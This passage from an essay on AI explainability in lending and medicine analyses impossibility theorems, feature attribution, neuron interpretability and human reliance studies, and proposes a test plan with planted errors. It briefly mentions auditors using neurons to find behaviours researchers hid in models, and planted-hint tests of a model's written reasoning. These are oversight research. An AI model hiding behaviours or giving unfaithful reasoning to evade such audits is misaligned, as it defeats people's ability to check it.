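| Scorecard | How does the system decide? | Underwriter, applicant or auditor who wants to redo the calculation | That the card really makes the decision, and from correct facts |
| Feature attribution | Why this score? | Developer or auditor looking for inputs that shouldn't count | The comparison group, and how exact the estimates are |
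| Counterfactual | Why not approval, and how could I get it? | Applicant deciding whether to object or reapply | That the change is possible and doesn't cost points elsewhere |
| Similar past cases | What else looked like this? | Doctor forming a second opinion | What counts as similar, and whether the outcomes are known |
| Cited source | Is this claim true? | Underwriter or chatbot user checking a text | That the passage supports the claim |
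| Model's written reasoning | What steps did the model write down? | Developer or monitor looking for errors | Results of a planted-hint test on the same product |
| Concept-based system | What did the system detect? | Doctor or safety driver who can compare it with what they see | Accuracy of each concept, and a test with random words |

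## How far complexity limits explanation

Most of these methods leave something out. A concept-based system that relies on five concepts misclassifies some photos the original model got right, and a three-line refusal letter omits nearly everything the model computed. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that such losses are mathematically unavoidable for complex models and that some laws on explanation may therefore demand the impossible. Developers could use this argument against much of the design duty. Rao's central theorem is correct, but it excuses them from far less than the paper suggests.

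### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao treats a model as a function that takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as a score. An explanation is another function that returns roughly the same outputs and is simple enough for people to understand. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes the function. This length is very low for a four-line scorecard and presumably high for a neural network with billions of weights, although nobody can calculate it for the network because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

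Suppose a reader can follow explanations of up to k bits. The error she has to live with is:

ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any explanation g with K(g) ≤ k

"Error" can mean the average disagreement between f and g over the inputs that occur in practice, or the largest disagreement on any possible input.

Any explanation simpler than the model, meaning one that a shorter program can compute, must differ from the model on at least one input. If an explanation matched the model on every input, any program that computed the explanation would also compute the model, so the explanation wouldn't be simpler. This proof applies to every model and every explanation method, but it doesn't establish how often the explanation and the model differ, or by how much.

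### How fast explanations grow

Rao gauges the size of the problem using models whose output changes gradually. In these models, each input runs from 0 to 1, and the output never changes by more than the largest change in any single input. If an applicant's income changes by 0.05 and her debts by 0.02, her score changes by at most 0.05.

A lookup table can explain any such model. The developer divides the range of each input into equal parts, which sorts possible applicants into cells, and lists the model's output at the centre of each cell. To keep the error to 0.1, every applicant must be within 0.1 of the centre of her cell in each input. Each cell can therefore be 0.2 wide, which gives five parts per input and 5 × 5 = 25 cells for two inputs.

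| Inputs | Cells for an error of at most 0.1 | Cells for an error of at most 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 32 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1,024 |
| 20 | 95 trillion (about 10^14) | 1 million |

Rao's own condition lets small changes in several inputs add up, so it requires even more cells (64 for two inputs and about 10^27 for 20). Under either version, nobody could read the table for a credit model with 20 inputs. Accepting a larger error makes the table much smaller, but a million cells is still far too many to read, and an error of 0.25 would make the table useless for anyone near the cut-off.

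However, the table is only one possible explanation, and often much longer than necessary. A model that averages its 20 inputs satisfies the condition, and its formula fits on one line. Rao offers a further theorem meant to show that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but it can't be right for every model of this kind. A model that gives everybody 0.5 also satisfies the condition, and "everybody gets 0.5" explains it perfectly. Some functions of 20 inputs do rise and fall in nearly every cell and have no short description, but a developer can't show that its model is one of them just by counting the inputs.

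Real inputs also tend to move together, as Rao points out. If a model takes 1,000 inputs but the data lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the size of the table depends on the 10 dimensions rather than the 1,000 inputs. A borrower's salary, tax and pension contributions, for example, usually rise and fall together. If 20 facts about borrowers varied in only three independent ways, the table would need about 125 cells instead of 95 trillion.

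### The three-way conflict

Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. Lawmakers would have to restrict some uses to simpler models, tolerate a stated amount of error, or give up explanations people can follow. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU AI Act may contradict itself, because it calls for people to be able to interpret the output of systems that are both complex and accurate.

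The proof relies on this bound:

largest error ≥ the smallest possible difference between two outputs

For a model that only approves or refuses, the bound means that a simpler explanation must get at least one possible applicant wrong. For a score that can take any value, the smallest possible difference is zero, so the bound doesn't guarantee any error. The bound doesn't grow with the model's complexity in either case, although the proof of the three-way conflict assumes that it does. A later theorem in the paper does link the error to complexity, but its proof turns a negative exponent into a positive one halfway through. The paper therefore shows only that a short explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, not that the error matters to anybody.

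Rao has a better argument that short explanations make large errors, but it covers only one special case. If a yes-or-no function assigns its outputs by coin toss, then almost certainly no explanation less than a sixth as long gets more than three quarters of them right. But a credit model is useful only because borrowers' behavior isn't random. It predicts how new borrowers will behave from patterns in old records, and patterns make short descriptions possible. Those patterns may still be too intricate for a person to follow, which can only be found out by trying to explain them.

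The charge against Article 13 is also weak because the article requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, not that they receive a simplified version of the model. An underwriter can do both if she knows what a score means, what period it covers and what its error rate is, even if she couldn't predict the next applicant's score.

### Inputs that never occur

Rao also claims that a simpler explanation must have some average error over the inputs that occur. This is false when some possible inputs never occur.

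Suppose the shortest program for a credit model is a million bits long. A thousand of those bits encode a scorecard that gives the model's decision on every application a real person could make. The other 999,000 encode arbitrary outputs for impossible applicants, such as people aged 300. The scorecard alone is a thousand times shorter than the full program, but its average error on the applications the bank receives is zero.

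Rao's argument by contradiction does not exclude this case. It adds corrections to the short program for the inputs that never occur, and claims that the result would describe the model in fewer bits than its shortest description. But the corrections can take as many bits as the short program saved. Here they take about 999,000, which brings the total back to a million, so there is no contradiction.

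Nobody would deliberately build a credit model like this. But neural networks do return outputs for inputs that no customer would submit, such as a photo of random static. An explanation for a nurse can ignore those outputs.

An auditor can't easily ignore inputs that differ from those used to test an explanation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that people began studying how language models work internally partly to predict what the models would do in unexpected situations. If a fraudster learns to forge payslips in a way that suits a bank's model, the bank will receive files unlike any in its records. A short explanation that fits last year's applications perfectly could then mislead everyone who relies on it. The developer should therefore state which inputs it used to test the explanation, and repeat the test when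 the applications change.

### Explanations that don't copy the model

An applicant doesn't need to know how the model treats everybody else. In the example with the gradual model, her own score predicts, to within 0.1, the score of everyone whose inputs are all within 0.1 of hers. An explanation that covers only inputs close to hers can therefore be much shorter than an explanation of the whole model.

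Rao extends this to neighbourhoods of any size and concludes that the length of the explanation grows very slowly as the neighbourhood widens, but the proof works only for small neighbourhoods. For larger ones, it describes a program that finds the right cell and returns its value, but allows no space to store those values. If the result held for any size, a neighbourhood large enough to include every possible applicant would also have a short explanation, and the 95 trillion cells would no longer be a problem.

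A local explanation therefore needs to specify which cases it covers. If a bank tells an applicant, "With €300 more income a month, we would have approved you," it can check that claim by changing the income in the applicant's file and rerunning the model. But it can't infer from this one case that "income matters most in our decisions," because that is a claim about every applicant.

Rao's definition also excludes much of what people usually call an explanation. If the lending assistant calls an applicant's income unstable because her April payslip was €1,200 lower than her March one, that reason doesn't predict the model's output for anyone else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a different definition for research on the insides of neural networks, in which explanations should describe the causes at work in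 the model and be open to disproof. The claim about the April payslip could meet a test like that, because someone can raise the April figure, rerun the assistant and see whether it still calls the income unstable.

Conversely, a function that reproduces a model's outputs perfectly can still misidentify the basis for them. Suppose the model marks down applicants with certain surnames, the short explanation marks down applicants from certain postcodes, and both pick out exactly the same people. The explanation would have no error in Rao's sense, but it would hide the discrimination by surname.

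The length of a program also does not measure how hard it is for people to understand. Anyone can use a phone book, even though it contains a great deal of information, and ten lines of code can baffle an expert. Rao acknowledges the need for measures that better match human thinking.

Rao's practical recommendations are more useful than the impossibility claim. One is that regulators should specify, for each purpose, which inputs an explanation has to cover, how much error it may contain and what form it should take. For a refusal letter, that might mean the applicant's own file, no error in the stated changes, and three lines of plain language. For an audit, it might mean last year's applications, 2% disagreement and a scorecard of up to 15 lines.

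### The same credit for opposite behaviour

Other impossibility results concern particular explanation methods and have more direct consequences for developers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines feature attribution methods, including two popular ones, SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

Both methods are "complete", meaning the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. They are also "linear", so if a model only adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input gets the credit it would have got by itself.

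Two models each take a single input, x, the amount of credit an applicant already uses. The baseline is an applicant who uses none (x = 0), and the applicant in this example has x = 1.

| x | f(x) = x | h(x) = 3x − 2x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

Both models' outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the applicant, and there is only one input, so its attribution is 1 in each model. But the slope of f at x = 1 is 1, while the slope of h is 3 − 4 = −1, so the applicant would improve her score by using more credit under f and less under h. She can't tell from the attribution which model the bank has.

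Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. For any two ways in which a flexible model might respond to small changes in an applicant's file, there can be two models, one responding each way, that give the input the same credit. Someone who sees only the credits therefore has no guarantee of predicting the effect of a change better than a coin toss would. Models made of joined straight lines are enough for the proof, and ordinary neural networks can produce those.

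This result describes the worst case, and a developer might reply that the credits are more reliable for real models. The credits do have the right sign when a model is a straight line, but the researchers also found that the sign was wrong for at least a quarter of the curves in a simple family.

They then trained small neural networks on eight standard datasets and used the credits to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near a given case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method worked well on images.

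Rerunning the model with a changed input does show how that change affects the output. A bank needs only one extra run to learn how €300 more income would change an applicant's score. Harder questions take more runs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing the ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms, provided that the output can't jump too abruptly. That many runs would take 20 seconds at a millisecond each, but would cost $200 with a language model at one cent per run.

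The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, so this method can't map a whole model. It suits questions that are already precise, and the researchers mainly advise defining the task before choosing a method. A developer skips that step by offering SHAP credits as "explanations" without specifying what people should use them for.

### Rankings that change with every retraining

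A letter or report often ranks the inputs by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of strongly related inputs can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model relies more on one input than on another, the ranking puts that input higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training process might produce.
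- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

The main example is income and the ratio of debt to income. The two overlap so much that a model can rely on either, and which one it relies on more depends on chance events in training. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another run on the same data produces a model that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to put the same feature first for both models. If that feature is income, the ranking is unfaithful to the second model.

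Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, has verified this proof, which assumes only that retraining can reverse the order. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

The theorem doesn't prevent a bank from giving an applicant the true reasons for its refusal. One model refused her, and a ranking can be both faithful to that model and complete, though the ranking may change when the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender's stated reason as a coin flip when it depends on the random starting point of training. That is a fair criticism of the training process, since chance may also affect the applicant's result, but a letter that names what the deployed model relied on is still accurate.

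The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the credit they give to each input, and report a tie when two inputs are about equal. This works well for a claim about how lending models of this type generally behave, or for an audit that should still hold after the next update. It would be the wrong method for a refusal letter, because the average describes all the models rather than the one used to assess the applicant.

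Developers can also reduce the instability through model design. In tests on models built from decision trees, where related inputs had a correlation of 0.9, trees three levels deep used the favoured input about 1.3 times as often as a similar one, while trees ten levels deep used it about 2.5 times as often. Caraker and colleagues argue that the instability is also a foreseeable risk that providers have to disclose under Article 13. That seems right where someone uses the rankings to look for discrimination, since an audit could clear a model and then find discrimination in its retrained version.

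### How much of the opacity is ignorance

The theorems would hold no matter how much researchers learned about neural networks. But models are also hard to explain because people don't know what their internal parts do, and research can reduce that ignorance.

A neuron in a neural network is a small unit that produces a number, which is large when the input contains something the neuron responds to. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to separate the mixtures.

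In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

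Some of the apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

The jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress, because the models, tools and criteria all changed. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features from those additional networks.

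In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They worked at Anthropic, which had called neurons an unnatural unit three years earlier. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions on two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

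Plausible explanations of what neurons do deserve some suspicion. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found activity that appeared to track the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that AI researchers have the same problem, because several popular methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. A developer can guard against this by running its explanation method on an untrained copy of the model. If the results look just as good, the explanations of the trained model aren't evidence of anything it learned.

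A description that predicts what a neuron will do is better evidence than one that merely sounds right. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, tests descriptions this way. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since almost anyone could tell a passage about the Titanic from a random one. In the same study, switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity examined increased the original model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

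Even so, readable parts don't make an explanation short. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than that 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At one neuron label per second, a person would need more than three days to read the labels for a single token in the largest model.

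Both sides can be right, because Cammarata's claim is about individual neurons and the count is of how many work together. Nobody has to read all 286,000 labels to answer a narrower question, such as whether anything that detects nationality affected a loan recommendation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. They also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. None of these studies tested lending, and a list of neurons would be no use in a refusal letter, but an auditor could use the list to decide which changes to the applicant's file to test.

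The bank can't do this work itself if it rents a closed model, because only the developer can look inside it. The studies examined models that anyone can download. As neurons become easier to interpret, developers of closed models will find it harder to argue that nobody could have known what was happening inside them.

### Which duties the limits rule out

The theorems and experiments affect possible duties very differently:

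| Possible duty | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|
| A short explanation that matches a complex model on every possible input | Impossible |
| A ranking of related inputs with no ties that stays faithful after every retraining | Impossible |
| Advice to applicants based only on SHAP credits | Unreliable, but the developer can test the advice by running the model |
| A short approximation with a stated error on stated inputs | Possible for some models, and the developer has to find out |
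| A readable account of everything inside a large language model | Out of reach in 2026 |
| The effect of a specific change to one applicant's file | No obstacle |
| What a score means, how well calibrated it is and for whom it tends to fail | No obstacle |

The limits don't apply to the last row because a developer can get this information from the product's definition and by comparing outputs with outcomes, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

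Regulators should avoid the words "full explanation", because nobody can fully explain a complex model in a form that people can follow. The EU's Court of Justice avoided this problem in the Dun & Bradstreet case by asking for an account of how the company had treated one woman's data, not of the whole model.

A developer that says a requirement is impossible to meet should also have to support the claim with results from its own model. By Rao's reasoning, a requirement is impossible only if no explanation of the permitted length achieves the permitted error for that model. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so citing the theorem isn't enough. The developer can build the best short explanation it can, test it on real applications and publish how often the explanation disagrees with the model. Rudin's milder proposal would have companies report how accurate an interpretable model is at the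 same task, which would give a useful figure for comparison.

Suppose the best 15-line scorecard disagrees with the bank's model on 2% of applications. The bank could give auditors the scorecard along with that figure, and run the model itself when preparing letters to applicants. If the two disagree on 30%, the scorecard is no use as an explanation, and the bank has to ask whether the complex model predicts repayment well enough to justify using it for mortgages.

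## Testing whether people understand

A 15-line scorecard that agrees with the bank's model on 98% of applications may still not help the underwriter. The developer can measure agreement by running both programs on the same applications, but it can only find out whether the explanation works by giving it to people and seeing what they do with it.

### Five measures

Prediction is the most direct test of understanding. An underwriter who knows how a score works should be able to guess roughly what it will be for a new file, or whether another €300 of income would change the result. Her error is the gap between her guess and the model:

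prediction error = |model's output − her guess of that output|

A related skill is knowing where a system tends to fail. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) studies how to teach people a language model's failure patterns, and argues for measuring whether they can then anticipate the model's errors.

Spotting errors is a separate measure, because someone can predict a model's answers well without noticing when they are wrong. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures both how often people correctly judge an answer right or wrong and how often their feedback on a wrong answer leads to a right one. An underwriter may suspect that "Income unstable" is wrong, but she can correct it only if she sees that the applicant took unpaid leave in April.

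Decisions that people make with an AI's help need to be compared with those the person makes alone and those the AI makes alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with an AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. The AI made people much more accurate, but they were still less accurate with its help than the AI was alone.

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accepting its wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting its right advice is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measure appropriate reliance.

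Reading level is the cheapest measure, since software can calculate it. The common Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A high reading grade is a good reason to rewrite a letter, but a low one doesn't show that people understand it. The first sentence of the eye-screening letter, "The photo of your left eye shows signs of damage from diabetes", has 12 words and 17 syllables, which gives it a grade of about 6. "Nine per cent default" gets a grade below 1, yet underwriters can still mistake the period it covers.

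### A case where agreement rises and accuracy doesn't

Suppose underwriters make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 80 times. The developer then adds explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| They follow the AI when it is right | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| They follow the AI when it is wrong | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Total agreement with the AI | 80 | 92 |
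| Correct decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The developer could report that agreement rose from 80% to 92%, but accuracy did not change. The explanations made people more likely to follow advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. Underreliance fell from 12.5% to 5% of the cases where the advice was right, while overreliance rose from 50% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

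Equal accuracy can still hide harm. In eye screening, a nurse might avoid six needless referrals but send home six more people with serious eye disease.

The result also depends on how often the AI is right:

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of its right answers that people follow, and w is the share of its wrong answers that they follow. If people behave as in the table but the AI is right 95% of the time, the same explanations raise their accuracy from about 86% to 91%, though people would reach 95% by agreeing with every answer. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the explanations lower people's accuracy from 72.5% to 65%. A developer can therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look useful by testing it on cases the AI usually gets right.

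The table doesn't show whether the underwriters who agreed with the AI had already reached the same answer. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a two-step test, in which people decide, see the AI's advice and decide again. Suppose the underwriters' first decisions had differed from the AI's in 20 of the 80 cases where it was right and in 14 of the 20 cases where it was wrong.

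| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| They switch to the AI's right answer | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| They keep their own right answer | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |

A good explanation would raise both percentages. But deciding before seeing the recommendation can itself make people more careful. If the finished product shows the recommendation as soon as the underwriter opens the file, the developer should test it that way too.

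### Why ratings are not enough

Many developers would rather ask people whether they trust or understand the system, which is quick and tends to produce favorable results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) show what can go wrong. They gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta that was wrong half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

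On a seven-point scale, people rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 when it gave an explanation for a right answer and 5.51 when it gave one for a wrong answer. Without explanations or sources, the ratings were below 3. People clearly liked the explanations, but their ratings contained no information about whether the answer was right. Their decisions were more revealing:

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
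|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Scores were low partly because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly unaided. Theta's text also came from 2024 models. Still, a company that had only collected ratings would have judged the explanations a success.

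People can also misjudge their own understanding, just as most of the students who wrote explanations of the eye-screening tool wrongly thought they had written clearly. Ratings therefore can't replace a test with right and wrong answers, but they are useful. A nurse who finds a screen tiresome may stop reading it, and the developer should know that.

### Four older experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether simple, visible models help people, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's assistance. Some saw a model that used only two facts and showed its arithmetic, while others saw one that used eight and hid its arithmetic. Both models gave the same prices for the apartments in the comparison, so only the presentation differed.

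People who saw the simple, visible model were better at predicting its prices, but no more inclined to follow it when that would have helped them. The researchers also included an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the arithmetic corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't.

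The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd floor plan. When they added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference nearly disappeared. People also corrected the visible models better in an experiment where they made their own estimates first. So developers can't assume that people who understand how a model works will notice when it fails. A one-line warning that a case is unlike most others may help them more than the full calculation.

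Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI alone would have done even better. They therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks (judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering law school admission questions) and ended up with about 100 in each group.

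On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed only its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Yet on the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the most elaborate explanations found the AI helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. This experiment is the best reason to compare an explanation with a plain confidence figure rather than with nothing.

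In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them got AI predictions with explanations and 231 got predictions alone. Two cases had no AI input, to establish a baseline (HealthDay, 2023).

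Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and adding explanations didn't significantly reduce that drop. Medical training evidently didn't enable the clinicians to use the explanations to detect the bias. The study used written cases, which leave out colleagues and second looks, so the figures may not carry over to a ward, but the result weakens the case for relying on a human reviewer to catch a biased model.

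*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a more hopeful result. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve by hand, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Directions in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. People were also more careful when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

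The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. That is plausible, but they built the mazes so that every mistake was visible in the explanation. The attributions and written reasons that real models produce may not reveal every mistake.

### Newer evidence with language models

The broadest recent evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI in which AI agents find, read and code the studies. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The team's 2024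 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, showed the same pattern.

People improved more over working alone in studies where the AI gave an explanation. This seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, but the arithmetic above offers one way to reconcile the findings. If the AI is usually better than the person, anything that makes people agree with it will raise their scores. The meta-analysis compares different studies, so it can't establish that explanations caused the gain, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part exploratory. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

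Doctors can become more accurate with a language model and still accept its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. Their invitation to the study didn't mention that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but relied on the model in cases where they shouldn't have. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would have missed this false reliance.

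Some studies can't detect this problem. The experiment in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation its researchers acknowledge. In such a study, an explanation that made everyone follow the advice would appear perfect.

In medical imaging, explaining an AI's prediction may help doctors little more than the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when the AI also marked the relevant areas. The last increase wasn't statistically significant. Each surgeon went through the three stages in the same order, so it might also have come from looking at the scan again.

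Some results are better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of them, explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also showed signs of overreliance or similar biases, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or the clinicians were short of time.

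### Why the results conflict

The effort of checking explains much of the disagreement. A highlighted path through a huge maze saves work and exposes the mistake. Highlighted words in a short beer review save little work, because the reader still has to read the review. Sources in the Theta experiment were easy to check, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links, though the people who clicked may just have been more careful.

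Explanations can also help by accident, when they contain a contradiction that exposes a wrong answer. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million. Readers could divide the figures and see that the share was about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. An explanation without the figures would have been more convincing but less useful, so developers should be careful about removing details that let readers catch mistakes.

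Expertise matters because it gives a reader something to check an explanation against. A dermatologist, unlike a patient, can look for the "blue-gray ovoid nests" that a system reports. But the clinicians in Jabbour's study had expertise and still followed the biased model. Most research on reliance involves neither experts nor patients. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were mostly laypeople or online workers, and about half of the papers listed this as a limitation. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers benefited less from AI than other participants, so a developer shouldn't use them as stand-ins for underwriters.

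The effect of explanations also depends on the task and the kind of errors the AI makes. On book reviews, unlike the other two tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people about five points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues note that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided. Participants may also have learned to distrust the AI, because they found out after each review whether they had been right, whereas loan underwriters find out whether a decision was right years later, if ever.

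Occasionally an explanation of a wrong answer even leads people to the right one. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports this for people reading radiology reports when both their first judgement and the AI's were wrong. The explanation seems to have made them think again. Nobody can tell from published averages whether a particular explanation will help a particular group of readers, because so many factors are involved, so each developer has to test its own explanations.

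### A test plan for the lending assistant

The company behind the lending assistant wants to release a version that gives reasons for its recommendations and links each reason to a payslip. The figures below are one workable choice.

The company recruits underwriters from several banks, some of them new to the job and none of whom helped design the product. They work at their usual speed of four minutes per file. Before the main test, about 15 of them think aloud while using the assistant, and the company fixes whatever confuses them. Sixteen people similarly thought aloud while using ChatGPT before the Theta experiment.

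It then divides the others at random into three groups. The first works without the assistant. The second sees the assistant's recommendation and the line "In tests, underwriters agreed with 8 in 10 findings like this". The third sees the same, plus the reasons and links. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the reasons.

**What they see.** Everyone judges 40 old files, and the assistant is wrong on eight of them. The company should plant errors of different kinds:

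- three in which the assistant misreads a document, for instance by treating unpaid leave as a pay cut
- three in which it marks down seasonal workers, to imitate a biased model
- two in which the linked payslip doesn't support the stated reason

In four of the other 32 files, the recommendation is right but the reasons are taken from other files. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar test on doctors, who didn't know the explanations were faulty. If underwriters accept mismatched reasons as readily as real ones, they aren't using the reasons.

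Senior underwriters first have to agree on the right answer for every file. For the intensive care simulation reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, researchers tried their cases on other doctors beforehand and found 93% agreement on which advice was safe. The company should drop files on which the underwriters disagree, because nobody can say what counts as a mistake on those files.

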